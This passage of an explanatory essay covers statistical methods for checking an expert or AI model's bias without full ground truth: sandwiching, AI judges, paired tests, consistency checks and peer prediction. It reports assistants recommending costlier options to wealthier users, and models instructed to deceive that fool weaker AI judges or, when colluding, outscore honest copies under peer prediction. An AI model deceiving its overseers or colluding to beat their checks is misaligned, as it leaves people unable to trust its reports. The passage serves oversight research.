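People using the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores, but fell well short of the best human performance. Their overconfidence is more worrying for a principal. When the four participants' combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, their answers were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. They sometimes accepted the model's confident false claims because they didn't know enough to challenge them. Without the known answers, the researchers would have seen how certain the participants were but not how often they were wrong.

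The experiment was easier than a real hard case, partly because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers excluded one person from each task who did far better than the rest without the model's help, since the design needs people who know less than the model. They did not conclude that talking to a model is a good enough way to supervise stronger ones. The model dates from 2022 and is far weaker than today's, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

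Later work has kept this structure but replaced some of the people with models. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the examples of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a smaller model's imperfect labels train a larger model, and evaluations written by models. These are much cheaper to run than experiments with human participants. But a sandwich still needs a top layer, either people who do better than the model or questions with settled answers, and fewer tasks have one as models improve. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a basic difficulty, which is that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need new methods of oversight. A sandwich can't test whether a method that works on exam questions also works on harder tasks that have no top layer.

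### How many answers the company needs

Suppose the company wants to know the AI's bias on novel projects to within 4, with 95% confidence. The average of n differences typically misses by their spread divided by √n, and about 95% of averages fall within 1.96 times that distance. Setting this equal to the margin of error and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × spread / margin)².

With the true answers, the only noise comes from the AI's scattered mistakes, which have a spread of 12. The company needs (1.96 × 12 / 4)² = 34.6 projects, which rounds up to 35. If it uses its own estimates instead, their variance adds to the AI's, so the spread of each difference is √(12² + 10²) = 15.6 on routine projects and √(12² + 60²) = 61.2 on novel ones.

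| Compare the AI's budgets with | Spread of one difference | Projects needed | Average difference approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 12 | 35 | 8 |
| The company's estimates, routine projects | 15.6 | 59 | 8 |
| The company's estimates, novel projects | 61.2 | 899 | 23 |

Because of the company's own average error, the 899 judged projects would give an estimate of 23, with a margin of 4, when the correct number is 8.

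AI models that mark other models' answers run into a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores from nine AI judges. With a single judge, reliability reached a ceiling however many questions the judge marked, because a judge's preference for some systems over others doesn't average out across questions. Anand attributes this ceiling to scoring each answer separately on a fixed scale, not to AI judges as such.

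The number of true answers the company needs rises quickly as the margin shrinks. A margin of 2 takes 139 projects and a margin of 1 takes 554. The company also needs more projects if the outside firm's figures scatter around the right budgets, but a spread of 5 only raises the number from 35 to 41. If the firm's figures are 5 too high on average, however, the estimated bias will be 5 too low, and adding more projects won't fix this. This is why Gottschalk and colleagues wanted four dentists to agree before they relied on their patient.

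Whether 35 answers are worth buying depends on how many projects they will help with. If the outside firm charged $10,000 per answer, they would cost $350,000. A bias of $8,000 per project adds that much to the combined budgets of about 44 projects, so a company that runs a hundred novel projects a year would recover the cost within six months if it could use the answers to remove the bias.

The company could also use the same 35 answers to test its own staff, as in a sandwiching experiment. It would hide the answers, ask the staff to estimate the projects, and compare their estimates with the answers. But staff estimates on novel projects have a spread of 60, so the company would learn their average error only to within about 20.

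### Combine a few true answers with many cheap ones

The company can easily make its own estimate for every project. These estimates are wrong on average, but a few true answers are enough to correct the average error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general way to do this, with margins of error that are valid however accurate the estimates are.

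The company gets true answers for a random sample of projects and makes its own estimates for those and for many others. The "true difference" is the AI's budget minus the right one, and the "cheap difference" is the AI's budget minus the company's estimate. Then

estimated bias = average true difference in the sample − λ × (average cheap difference in the sample − average cheap difference in the other projects),

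where λ is a weight that the company chooses.

For example, suppose the AI happened to overshoot more than usual in the sample of routine projects. The average true difference in the sample is 11. The average AI-estimated difference is 12 in the sample and 8 over thousands of other projects. The gap of 4 suggests that the sample contains unusually generous budgets, so the company should lower its figure of 11. With a weight of 0.59, the estimate is 11 − 0.59 × 4 = 8.6.

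If the company's estimates were all 15 too low, correcting them would raise both averages of those estimates by 15, and the gap between the averages would still be 4. The company's average error therefore cancels out, so nobody needs to know it. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the method stays unbiased for any fixed weight even if the cheap judgements are biased.

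The weight determines how much the cheap judgements help. If the company's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and it has a very large number of cheap estimates, the best weight is the AI's variance divided by the variance of a cheap difference. That is 144/244 = 0.59 on routine projects and 144/3,744 = 0.04 on novel ones. To get within 4 of the true bias, the company would then need this many true answers:

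| True answers needed | Routine projects | Novel projects |
|---|---|---|
| Without cheap estimates | 35 | 35 |
| With unlimited cheap estimates, weight 1 | 25 | 865 |
| With unlimited cheap estimates, best weight | 15 | 34 |

On routine projects, about 400 of the company's own estimates are enough to cut the number of true answers needed by more than half, to 15. On novel projects, even unlimited estimates only reduce the number from 35 to 34, and a company that gave them full weight would do far worse than if it had ignored them. A gap between the sample and the rest on novel projects mostly reflects the company's own scattered errors, which are typically around 60, so it is weak evidence about the AI's errors.

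### When the checker is weaker than the expert

In this example, the company's estimates cut the number of true answers needed by a factor of 1 + σ²/s², where σ is the spread of the AI's mistakes and s is the spread of the company's. On routine projects, the factor is 1 + 144/100 = 2.44. When the two spreads are equal, the factor is 2 and the estimates save half of the true answers. They save less than half when the company's spread is larger.

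Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a similar limit for yes-or-no scores, such as whether a model's answer is right. It applies if a cheap judge agrees with the true mark no more often than the evaluated model earns a good one. When the questions themselves have yes-or-no answers, this means the judge is no more accurate than the model. Under this condition, no unbiased method that combines the judge's marks with a random sample of true marks can reduce the number of true marks needed by more than half.

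Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten correct ones. It agrees with the truth on 90% of questions, the same as the model's accuracy, yet half of the answers it fails are right. The squared correlation between its marks and the true ones, ρ², is 0.44. Combined with the judge's marks, each true answer is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.8, true answers used alone. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

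An AI judge that usually agrees with the truth may not produce even a small saving, though developers often cite high agreement to justify using one. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the truth about 90% of the time and gives the model the correct average score, but its marks contain no information about which answers are wrong. A judge with 90% agreement can also overrate or underrate a model by 10 percentage points.

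A judge's average error can also depend on which model it is marking. Dorner and colleagues prove an extreme case for yes-or-no questions. Suppose several models are right wherever the judge is right, and each is also right on some questions that the judge gets wrong. Every extra correct answer disagrees with the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to mark the ten best models on MMLU in a mid-2024 ranking, the resulting order was badly scrambled.

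They then calculated the best possible savings on real data. On MMLU, the savings stayed below a factor of 2, often well below, except where the strongest models of the time marked a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where human experts compare chatbots' answers in pairs, GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability rather than a yes or no improved the savings somewhat. The models are old now, but the proof depends only on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it marks.

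The limit does not apply where checking is much easier than doing. For example, a program that runs code against a complete set of tests can be far more reliable than the model that wrote the code. Dorner and colleagues also expect larger savings where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. A judge's marks might save somewhat more if the cases are split into groups and each group is sampled separately. But in Dorner and colleagues' tests on strong models, adding the marks to such a grouped sample still rarely cut the number of true answers needed by more than half.

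Grouping does show where to collect the true answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) studies evaluations in which an AI rates every item and people rate only some, and finds it efficient to collect more of the human ratings where the AI's ratings are harder to predict. If half of the company's projects were routine and half novel, it could estimate the average bias across all of them to within 4 with 23 true answers, 9 on routine projects and 14 on novel ones. But those 14 would give the bias on novel projects only to within about 6. Estimating that bias to within 4 would take 34 true answers on novel projects.

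## Change what the expert stands to gain and compare its decisions

The company can measure part of the AI's bias without buying any true answers. In a paired test, it gives the AI the same case twice, changes only who gains from the decision, and compares the two decisions. The right decision is the same both times, so any consistent difference between the AI's decisions comes from the change in who gains.

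### What the difference measures

Suppose the firm that built the budget AI also sells project software, and the company suspects that the AI favours its maker. Staff make two copies of a novel project's file. One says that the project will use the maker's software, and the other names an unrelated supplier that charges the same price. Write b₀ for the bias that the AI shows with either supplier, and d for what it adds when its maker gains. The two budgets are

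θ + b₀ + d + e₁ and θ + b₀ + e₀,

and the difference between them is

d + (e₁ − e₀).

The right budget θ cancels, as it did when the company compared the AI's budgets with its own estimates. Over many pairs, the scattered mistakes average out and leave d. But b₀ cancels too, so the test measures only the part of the bias that depends on the maker's interest.

For example, if b₀ is 5, d is 6, and half of the novel projects use the maker's software, the average bias is 8, as before.

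| A novel project that needs 500 | AI's average budget | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| With the maker's software | 511 | 11 |
| With the unrelated supplier | 505 | 5 |

The test finds the extra bias of 6 in budgets that involve the maker's software. If the company subtracts 6 from each of those budgets, the average squared bias falls from 73 to 25. The remaining bias of 5 affects every project, and the test would still have returned 6 if that shared bias had been 50.

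The test needs fairly few cases, and it doesn't use the company's own estimates, which have a spread of 60. If the AI's mistakes on the two copies are unrelated, the difference has a spread of about 17 (12 × √2), and the company needs 70 pairs to measure d to within 4. But the AI will probably misread both copies in similar ways, and shared mistakes cancel. If half the variance is shared, 35 pairs are enough.

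If the company compared different projects instead, and needs varied between them with a standard deviation of 150, it would take nearly 11,000 projects with each supplier to reach the same margin.

The test assumes that the change does not affect the right decision. If the maker's software really costs 6 more to install, an unbiased AI would produce the same difference. The AI must also treat both copies as real work, since an AI that recognised a test could give both the same answer.

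### Estate agents selling their own homes

A human expert would remember seeing the same case twice, so researchers look for situations in which experts sometimes decide for themselves and sometimes for a client. Real estate agents, for example, sell both their own homes and their clients'. In the United States, the usual commission was 6% of the sale price, split between the buyer's and the seller's agents, and the seller's agent passed about half of their share to their firm. That left the agent about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar in the price, while they paid much of the cost of advertising and showing the house. If another week on the market costs the agent $200, waiting pays off for them only if it raises the price by more than $13,333. The owner of a $300,000 house would gladly wait a week for a smaller increase, and so would an agent selling their own home, who keeps the whole price.

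*Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) compared homes that real estate agents sold for themselves with homes they sold for clients. It covered about 98,000 sales of single-family homes in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including 3,330 homes owned by agents. The agents' homes sold for about 12% more than other homes on the same block, but they were also larger and newer. After adjustment for size, age, style, fittings, the city and year of sale, the block, and words in the listing, they still sold for 3.7% more, or about $7,700 at the median price, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

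An agent selling their own house has the owner's aims. In the paired test, the difference between these sales and agents' sales for clients should therefore capture all of the bias from the commission, provided that clients want the same balance of price and speed as agents do. Mistakes that agents make in both kinds of sale, such as undervaluing a certain style of house, cancel out.

The gap also changed with how much the owner could find out without the agent.

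| Sales compared | Extra price for agents' own homes | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the most varied housing | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| Blocks in between | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| Blocks with the most uniform housing | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| 1992–95 | 4.9% | 15.2 |
| 1996–99 | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| 2000–02 | 2.9% | 2.5 |

An owner on a street of near-identical houses can look at what the neighbours got. Where every house is different, past sales are a weaker guide and the agent's opinion counts for more. The comparison over time works the same way, because sale prices became easy to find online during the 1990s. In both comparisons, the price gap between the top and bottom groups is 2 percentage points. If the groups are independent, that is about 2.8 standard errors for the type of block and 2.2 for the period, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. The figures for days are much noisier,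 with standard errors of about 4 to 6.

If this reading is right, a researcher who had studied only the uniform blocks would have underestimated the gap on the varied ones by nearly half. Clients can't challenge advice they can't judge, so the same incentive does more damage where the expert's information advantage is larger.

### Other explanations for the gap

Levitt and Syverson argue against two explanations for the price gap: that agents own nicer homes in ways that the data miss, and that they work harder on their own sales. Either should make the agents' homes sell faster, but they sold more slowly. An owner would have to be very impatient, with a discount rate of about 140% a year, to turn down a 3.7% higher price rather than wait another 9.5 days. Neither patience nor a taste for risk explains why the gap is larger on blocks where the homes are more varied.

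The study's own estimates weaken the argument about speed, because some expensive features go with slower sales. Listings that mentioned granite sold for about 9% more and took 12 days longer, and agents' homes were more likely to have it. Homes described as "immaculate" sold faster, so good condition and luxury seem to have opposite effects on speed. A hidden luxury feature could therefore produce both the higher price and the longer wait for agents' homes.

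Levitt and Syverson also tried to estimate how much hidden quality could matter. Extrapolating from how their results changed as they added controls gave 3.4% and 5.7 days. Comparing sales handled by the same agent gave 2.9% and 6.5 days.

Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, think the problem is bigger than that. They studied sales in Atlanta and Phoenix. Levitt and Syverson had chosen 61 words and phrases from listings by hand, but Liu and colleagues used a statistical procedure to search the 2,000 most common words for any that helped predict either the price or whether an agent owned the home. The procedure kept about 600. Listings for agents' own homes tended to mention new things, such as paint and appliances, which suggests that agents renovate their homes before selling.

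Without the text, the extra price was 3.3% in Atlanta and 4.1% in Phoenix, similar to the Chicago result. With the text, it fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. The agents' homes generally did not take longer to sell, except in Phoenix during the housing bust of 2007 to 2009. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents don't use their knowledge against their clients. The published version, by Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), also attributes the earlier results to omitted information.

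The estimates don't fully support that conclusion. Comparing homes within the same small census area gave estimates of 1.7% in Atlanta and 1.5% in Phoenix, and the Atlanta estimate was statistically insignificant only because it was less precise. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* also reports that licensed sellers get about 1.6% more. Their spouses, siblings and parents do about as well, as we would expect if agents give better advice to people whose interests they share.

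Whether the researcher should adjust for fresh paint is also debatable. If agents paint their own homes because they know it pays, but don't suggest it to clients, the missing advice is part of what clients lose, and adjusting for the paint removes that loss from the measured gap. But if agents paint just because they like nice houses, the adjustment is right.

The gap seems to exist, but in recent markets it is probably nearer 1.5% than 3.7%. The evidence that it grows with the information advantage is mixed. In Atlanta and Phoenix, the gap measured without the listing text rose over the years, even though buyers and sellers gained more information online. But the study of licensed sellers and their relatives found smaller gaps where public property records were informative.

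### Doctors as patients

Comparing patients who are doctors with other patients varies how much the client knows. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) studies first births in California, matching mothers to the state's register of doctors. Obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery. They can recommend a caesarean for financial reasons to a patient who can't judge whether she needs it, but a patient who is a doctor may well notice.

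Outside hospitals owned by an insurer, mothers who were doctors were 2.1 percentage points (about 7%) less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers from educated families with similar risks. The whole difference came from caesareans decided on during labour, when the guidelines are often vague and there is no time for a second opinion. The difference shrank by about a fifth when the researchers compared mothers within the same hospital.

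Doctors may dislike surgery more than other people do, which would produce the same gap without any bias in the obstetricians. To test this, the study uses hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation, an insurer that pays for the care and employs most of the doctors on a salary. There, each caesarean costs the hospital money and the incentive runs the other way. These are the rates before any adjustment for risk:

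| Caesareans among first births | Mothers who are doctors | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer-owned hospitals | 31.0% | 26.1% |
| Other hospitals | 27.4% | 29.1% |

In insurer-owned hospitals, mothers who were doctors had more caesareans than other mothers, whereas a general dislike of surgery would have lowered their rate everywhere. After adjusting for risk, Johnson and Rehavi found that mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both kinds of hospital, while other mothers had a higher rate where the financial incentive favoured caesareans. Only 520 mothers in insurer-owned hospitals were doctors, so their 31.0% rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

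The comparison also helps show which kind of hospital is closer to the right rate, which a paired test can't do. Other mothers' rates differ by 3 points between the two kinds, but either kind could be closer. If well-informed patients get roughly the right treatment anywhere, then hospitals that profit from caesareans do too many and those that pay for them do too few. Doctors and their babies also had fewer complications, which is consistent with this, though doctors could be healthier for other reasons.

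### An AI assistant that knows how rich you are

Researchers can run the paired test directly on an AI instead of looking for situations that resemble one. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models the job of a personal assistant that recommends flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. They invented 32 users, covering every combination of differences in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each user made the same requests, and each assistant chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices. The researchers could therefore vary each attribute while holding the others fixed, even though in real life rich people also tend to have better jobs.

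Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area where the results were reliable. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was $92 on flights and $122 a month on insurance. Blocking access to the user's financial details largely eliminated the flight gaps. Blocking access to employment details instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, so removing an attribute that is only correlated with the cause can widen the gap.

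The assistants also drew on wealth when they had no profile and could only read the user's emails. With a full inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with a profile, and with subject lines alone there was no gap. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano looked up the financial details but hardly used them.

Most of these gaps are hard to call bias. A rich traveller who asks for a flight to Chicago may well prefer a better seat. If so, the right recommendation changes with wealth, and the paired test mixes bias with justified differences. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also had the users ask for the cheapest flight, a request with the same right answer for everyone.

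| Request for the cheapest flight | Gap between wealthy and low-income users |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $208 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $20 |

Gemini's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income ones, in a catalogue where the cheapest flight cost $91. Each average covers five recommendations, so even an obedient assistant's would be somewhat above $91, but equally so for both groups. For the other two models, stating the wish plainly removed most of the problem. A fixed price limit nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini.

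These gaps appeared even though the assistants earn no commission. The users were invented and were all either rich or in financial trouble, so gaps for real people may be smaller. The gap also doesn't measure anything the assistant does to every user alike. For example, an assistant that recommended $336 flights to every user who asked for the cheapest would have a gap of zero.

### When someone has to grade the answers

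We can compare budgets and air fares by subtracting them, but many AI answers are text, which someone has to grade first. Political bias is the main example. In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published tests that compare a model's answers to prompts about the same topic from opposing political sides. A tester might request one persuasive essay for a policy and another against it, then check whether the model puts the same effort into both.

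The grader's average error cancels only if it is the same for both essays. Write m₁ and m₀ for the grader's average errors on the two sides. The measured difference is then

d + (m₁ − m₀).

Suppose both essays deserve 7 out of 10, and the grader gives half a point too much to the side it prefers and half a point too little to the other. Their scores then differ by 1 point even though the model is even-handed. An AI grader with the same lean as the model would hide the model's lean, which is a risk when a company uses one of its models to grade another. Using graders with different leanings helps, because their disagreement gives some idea of the size of m₁ − m₀.

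Testing with political pairs also assumes that the model should treat both sides equally. That is sensible for essays on contested questions of values, but wrong for factual questions where the evidence clearly favours one side. A model that refuses both requests, or writes two equally poor essays, gets a perfect score for balance, so a tester has to measure refusals and quality separately.

Testing whether a model favours its maker is simpler than testing whether it favours text written by AI. The tester can swap the company names in two otherwise identical product descriptions, as with the software supplier. Labelling the same text "written by a person" and then "written by an AI" only measures the effect of the label, and the model may be responding to the style. To test the effect of style, the researcher needs a human and an AI version of, for example, the same job application, and somebody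 must judge whether the two are equally good. The paired test was meant to avoid the need for that kind of judgment.

### Check whether the answers fit together

A principal can sometimes find mistakes without knowing any right answers, because right answers have to agree with one another. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea to find a strong chess program that gave different values to equivalent positions, and a language model that predicted sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only improve.

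A failed check also puts a lower limit on the error. Suppose an AI gives a borrower a 60% chance of repaying and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of defaulting. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is too high by 10 points or more, though the check doesn't show which.

Later work on forecasting scored inconsistency by how much a trader could win by betting against the AI's odds. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate when the results came in. Consistency is therefore a useful proxy for accuracy, but an AI that gives a 70% chance of repayment and a 30% chance of default is consistent even if the true chance of repayment is 80%.

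The budget example shows which biases a check can find. Take two projects with no shared costs. The right budget for both together is the sum of the right budgets for each, so the company can ask the AI for all three figures. Leaving out scattered mistakes, three different AIs would answer as follows:

| | Project needing 100 | Project needing 500 | Both together (600) | Sum of the two minus the joint budget |
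|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 to every budget | 108 | 508 | 608 | 8 |
| Adds 2 to small projects and 14 to large ones, on a straight line | 102 | 514 | 617 | −1 |
| Adds 10% to every budget | 110 | 550 | 660 | 0 |

The check finds the constant bias exactly because the company knows that needs add up. The company could not find it from the budgets alone. If each figure also had random errors of typical size 12, the company would need 104 of these triples to measure the constant bias to within 4.

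But the check fails badly on the other two AIs. It makes the second appear to budget slightly too little, even though its budgets for the two projects are too high by 8 on average. The third adds a tenth to every project's budget and gets a perfect score. It overspends most on the largest projects, and training it on consistency alone would not correct this.

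## Compare the expert with other experts

An AI that adds a tenth to every budget can pass a check against its own answers, but its budgets can still differ noticeably from another AI's. Suppose a company runs its own budget agent and a rival agent on the same novel projects, and its own agent budgets 12 more on average. The right budget for each project is the same for both agents, so it cancels when we subtract one agent's budget from the other's. The difference between their biases is therefore 12, and at least one agent must be off by 6 or more on average.

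The comparison doesn't show which agent is biased. The company's agent could be 8 too high and the rival 4 too low, or the company's agent could be unbiased and the rival 12 too low. Both could also be too high, the company's agent by 30 and the rival by 18.

### What disagreement proves

The same reasoning works for yes-or-no decisions, even if the experts never see the same case. Suppose a court assigns claims to two judges at random, so that both face the same mix. Judge A accepts 30% of claims and Judge B accepts 50%. If both had decided every claim, they would have disagreed on at least 20%. That minimum occurs when B would also accept every claim that A accepts. If every claim has one right answer, exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points, and at least one judge is wrong on 10% of claims or more.

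Who is wrong depends on how many claims deserve a yes, which the court doesn't know:

| Claims that deserve a yes | Judge A wrong on at least | Judge B wrong on at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out bounds of this kind for courts. They can be wide. Judges A and B could disagree on as many as 80% of claims, if B would reject everything that A accepts. In the working-paper version, Fischman illustrates this with the US Supreme Court, where the justices vote on the same cases, so anyone can count their disagreements. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Those two rates alone imply that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases, and the actual figure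 was 41%.

With many judges, the lowest possible average error rate is the average distance between each judge's yes rate and the median judge's, weighted by caseload. Fischman applied this method to 2,593 asylum claims that Chinese applicants brought to the New York immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, one granted 2% and another 89%. If each claim had one right answer, the court decided at least about 20% of them wrongly. If a fifth of the claims could properly have been either granted or denied, the minimum falls to about 10%.

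This is a strong result from very little data, but a low minimum doesn't show that the judges make few mistakes. Two judges who each say yes half the time could disagree on every claim, yet their yes rates would give a minimum of zero. Two judges who make the same mistakes never disagree. Fischman points out that if a third judge who is always right joins such a court, disagreement goes up while the error rate goes down.

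### Estimate error rates from agreement

A principal can learn more when several experts judge the same cases. Suppose three experts answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right equally often whether the answer is yes or no. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent given the truth, so that one expert's mistake on a question makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. Two experts with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong:

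agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose we don't know any of the right answers, but experts A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

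The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that A is right only 10% of the time and the other two are each right less than half the time. The agreement rates fit both solutions equally well, so the principal has to assume that the experts mostly do better than chance.

Statisticians call this latent-class estimation, because each case belongs to a hidden class, here "yes" or "no". Dawid and Skene developed the best-known version in 1979. It estimates separate rates of false yeses and false noes for each expert, which a principal needs to measure a lean toward yes. With three experts, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each expert and the share of cases where the answer is yes. The experts' answers form eight patterns (yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no and so on). The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, which matches the number of unknowns.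 Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough if researchers apply them to two groups of patients with different rates of disease and each test's error rates are the same in both groups.

The estimates can be badly wrong if the experts share mistakes. Suppose A and B learned from the same faulty manual. Each is right 70% of the time, and they are wrong together on 25% of questions, so they agree on 90%. C is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, so C agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The formula then gives:

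| Expert | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 95% |
| C | 90% | 68% |

The method treats agreement between A and B as a sign of accuracy, so it underrates the best expert for disagreeing with them. With three experts, the three estimated accuracies fit the three agreement rates exactly, so the data can't show that the estimates are wrong. A fourth expert would allow some checks, since there would be six agreement rates and only four accuracies to estimate. Those checks can show that some experts resemble each other more than the rest, but if all four share a mistake equally, the method would still count their agreement as accuracy.

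For amounts such as budgets, comparing experts can show how scattered their mistakes are but not how biased they are. Suppose the difference between agent A's and agent B's answers has a variance of 225, between A's and C's 544, and between B's and C's 481. If their scattered mistakes are independent, the variance of A's is (225 + 544 − 481)/2 = 144, a standard deviation of 12. But as with a single agent, the answers could be the same if every agent's bias were higher and the true need were lower by the same amount. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow this kind of shift because it has only two possible answers.

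### Pay experts for agreeing with each other

A principal may also worry that experts will not report what they really think. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) addresses this with peer prediction, which pays an expert for how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose two reviewers each decide whether a budget is too high. Half of the budgets are, and each reviewer's private impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. A reviewer who thinks a budget is too high should expect the other to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The principal knows these figures and treats a report of "too high" as a 68% forecast that the other reviewer will also report "too high", and a report of "fine" as a 32% forecast. The principal then pays the reviewer 1 minus the squared error of the forecast.

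| What the reviewers do | A reviewer's average pay |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.78 |
| One reports the opposite while the other is honest | 0.65 for the liar |
| Both always report the opposite of what they think | 0.78 |
| Both always say "too high" without looking | 0.90 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, because neither reviewer gains by lying while the other is honest. But it is also an equilibrium for both to always report the opposite of what they believe, or for both to always say "too high", which pays the most. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) reports that people in experiments settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one. Some later schemes ensure that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, but at least one other equilibrium still pays the same.

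Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) gives a way to score respondents that doesn't require the principal to know the probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The scheme rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out more common than people predicted. If 30% of reviewers say a budget is too high when the typical prediction was 15%, each of them earns log₂(0.30/0.15) = 1 point. The 70% who said "fine", against a prediction of 85%, each lose about 0.3 points. People who hold a view tend to take it as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than others predict, which makes even a minority view worth reporting. The argument assumes many respondents who reason from the same starting beliefs.

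These scores depend on how an expert's reports relate to other people's, so they don't measure accuracy directly. Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rules measure it by correcting for errors in the reference answer. Suppose the reference is wrong 20% of the time, whichever answer is right. The principal pays the expert 4/3 for agreeing with the reference and deducts 1/3 for disagreeing. A right report then earns 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. Over many cases, the expert's average pay equals their accuracy, as it would with a perfect reference.

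If the principal doesn't know the reference's error rates, Liu and Chen estimate them from the experts' reports and use a randomly chosen colleague's report as the reference. The principal also has to know which of the two answers is more common overall, which is enough to rule out the solution in which the answers are swapped. Each expert then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, provided that there are enough experts and tasks and that each expert uses the same strategy on every task. The method still requires the experts' mistakes to be independent given the truth. On seven sets of human judgements, its scores ranked reports much as scores based on the truth did.

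### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to AI models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate, often much smaller model acts as predictor. It estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that supplied the extra answer scores

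log P(answer, with help) − log P(answer, without help).

For example, a model scores log 2 if its answer doubles the estimated probability of another model's answer. The idea is that a truthful answer helps to predict other models' answers, including their mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions and told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. An AI judge that marked the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction got better at telling honest from deceptive answers as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the predictor. The researchers explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. Training on peer prediction scores also restored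 most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when they trained it to deceive.

The results are less encouraging for judging individual answers. The correlation between a score and whether the answer was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. The researchers recommend choosing a predictor by testing it on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth. How well the method works also depends on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

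Collusion is another problem. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones when two or more were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium covers only a model that deviates alone.

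The scheme also rewards honesty, which is not the same as being unbiased. If the budget agent really estimates 508 for a project that needs 500, 508 is its honest answer. Other agents with the same bias would make that answer easy to predict.

### Mistakes that AI models share

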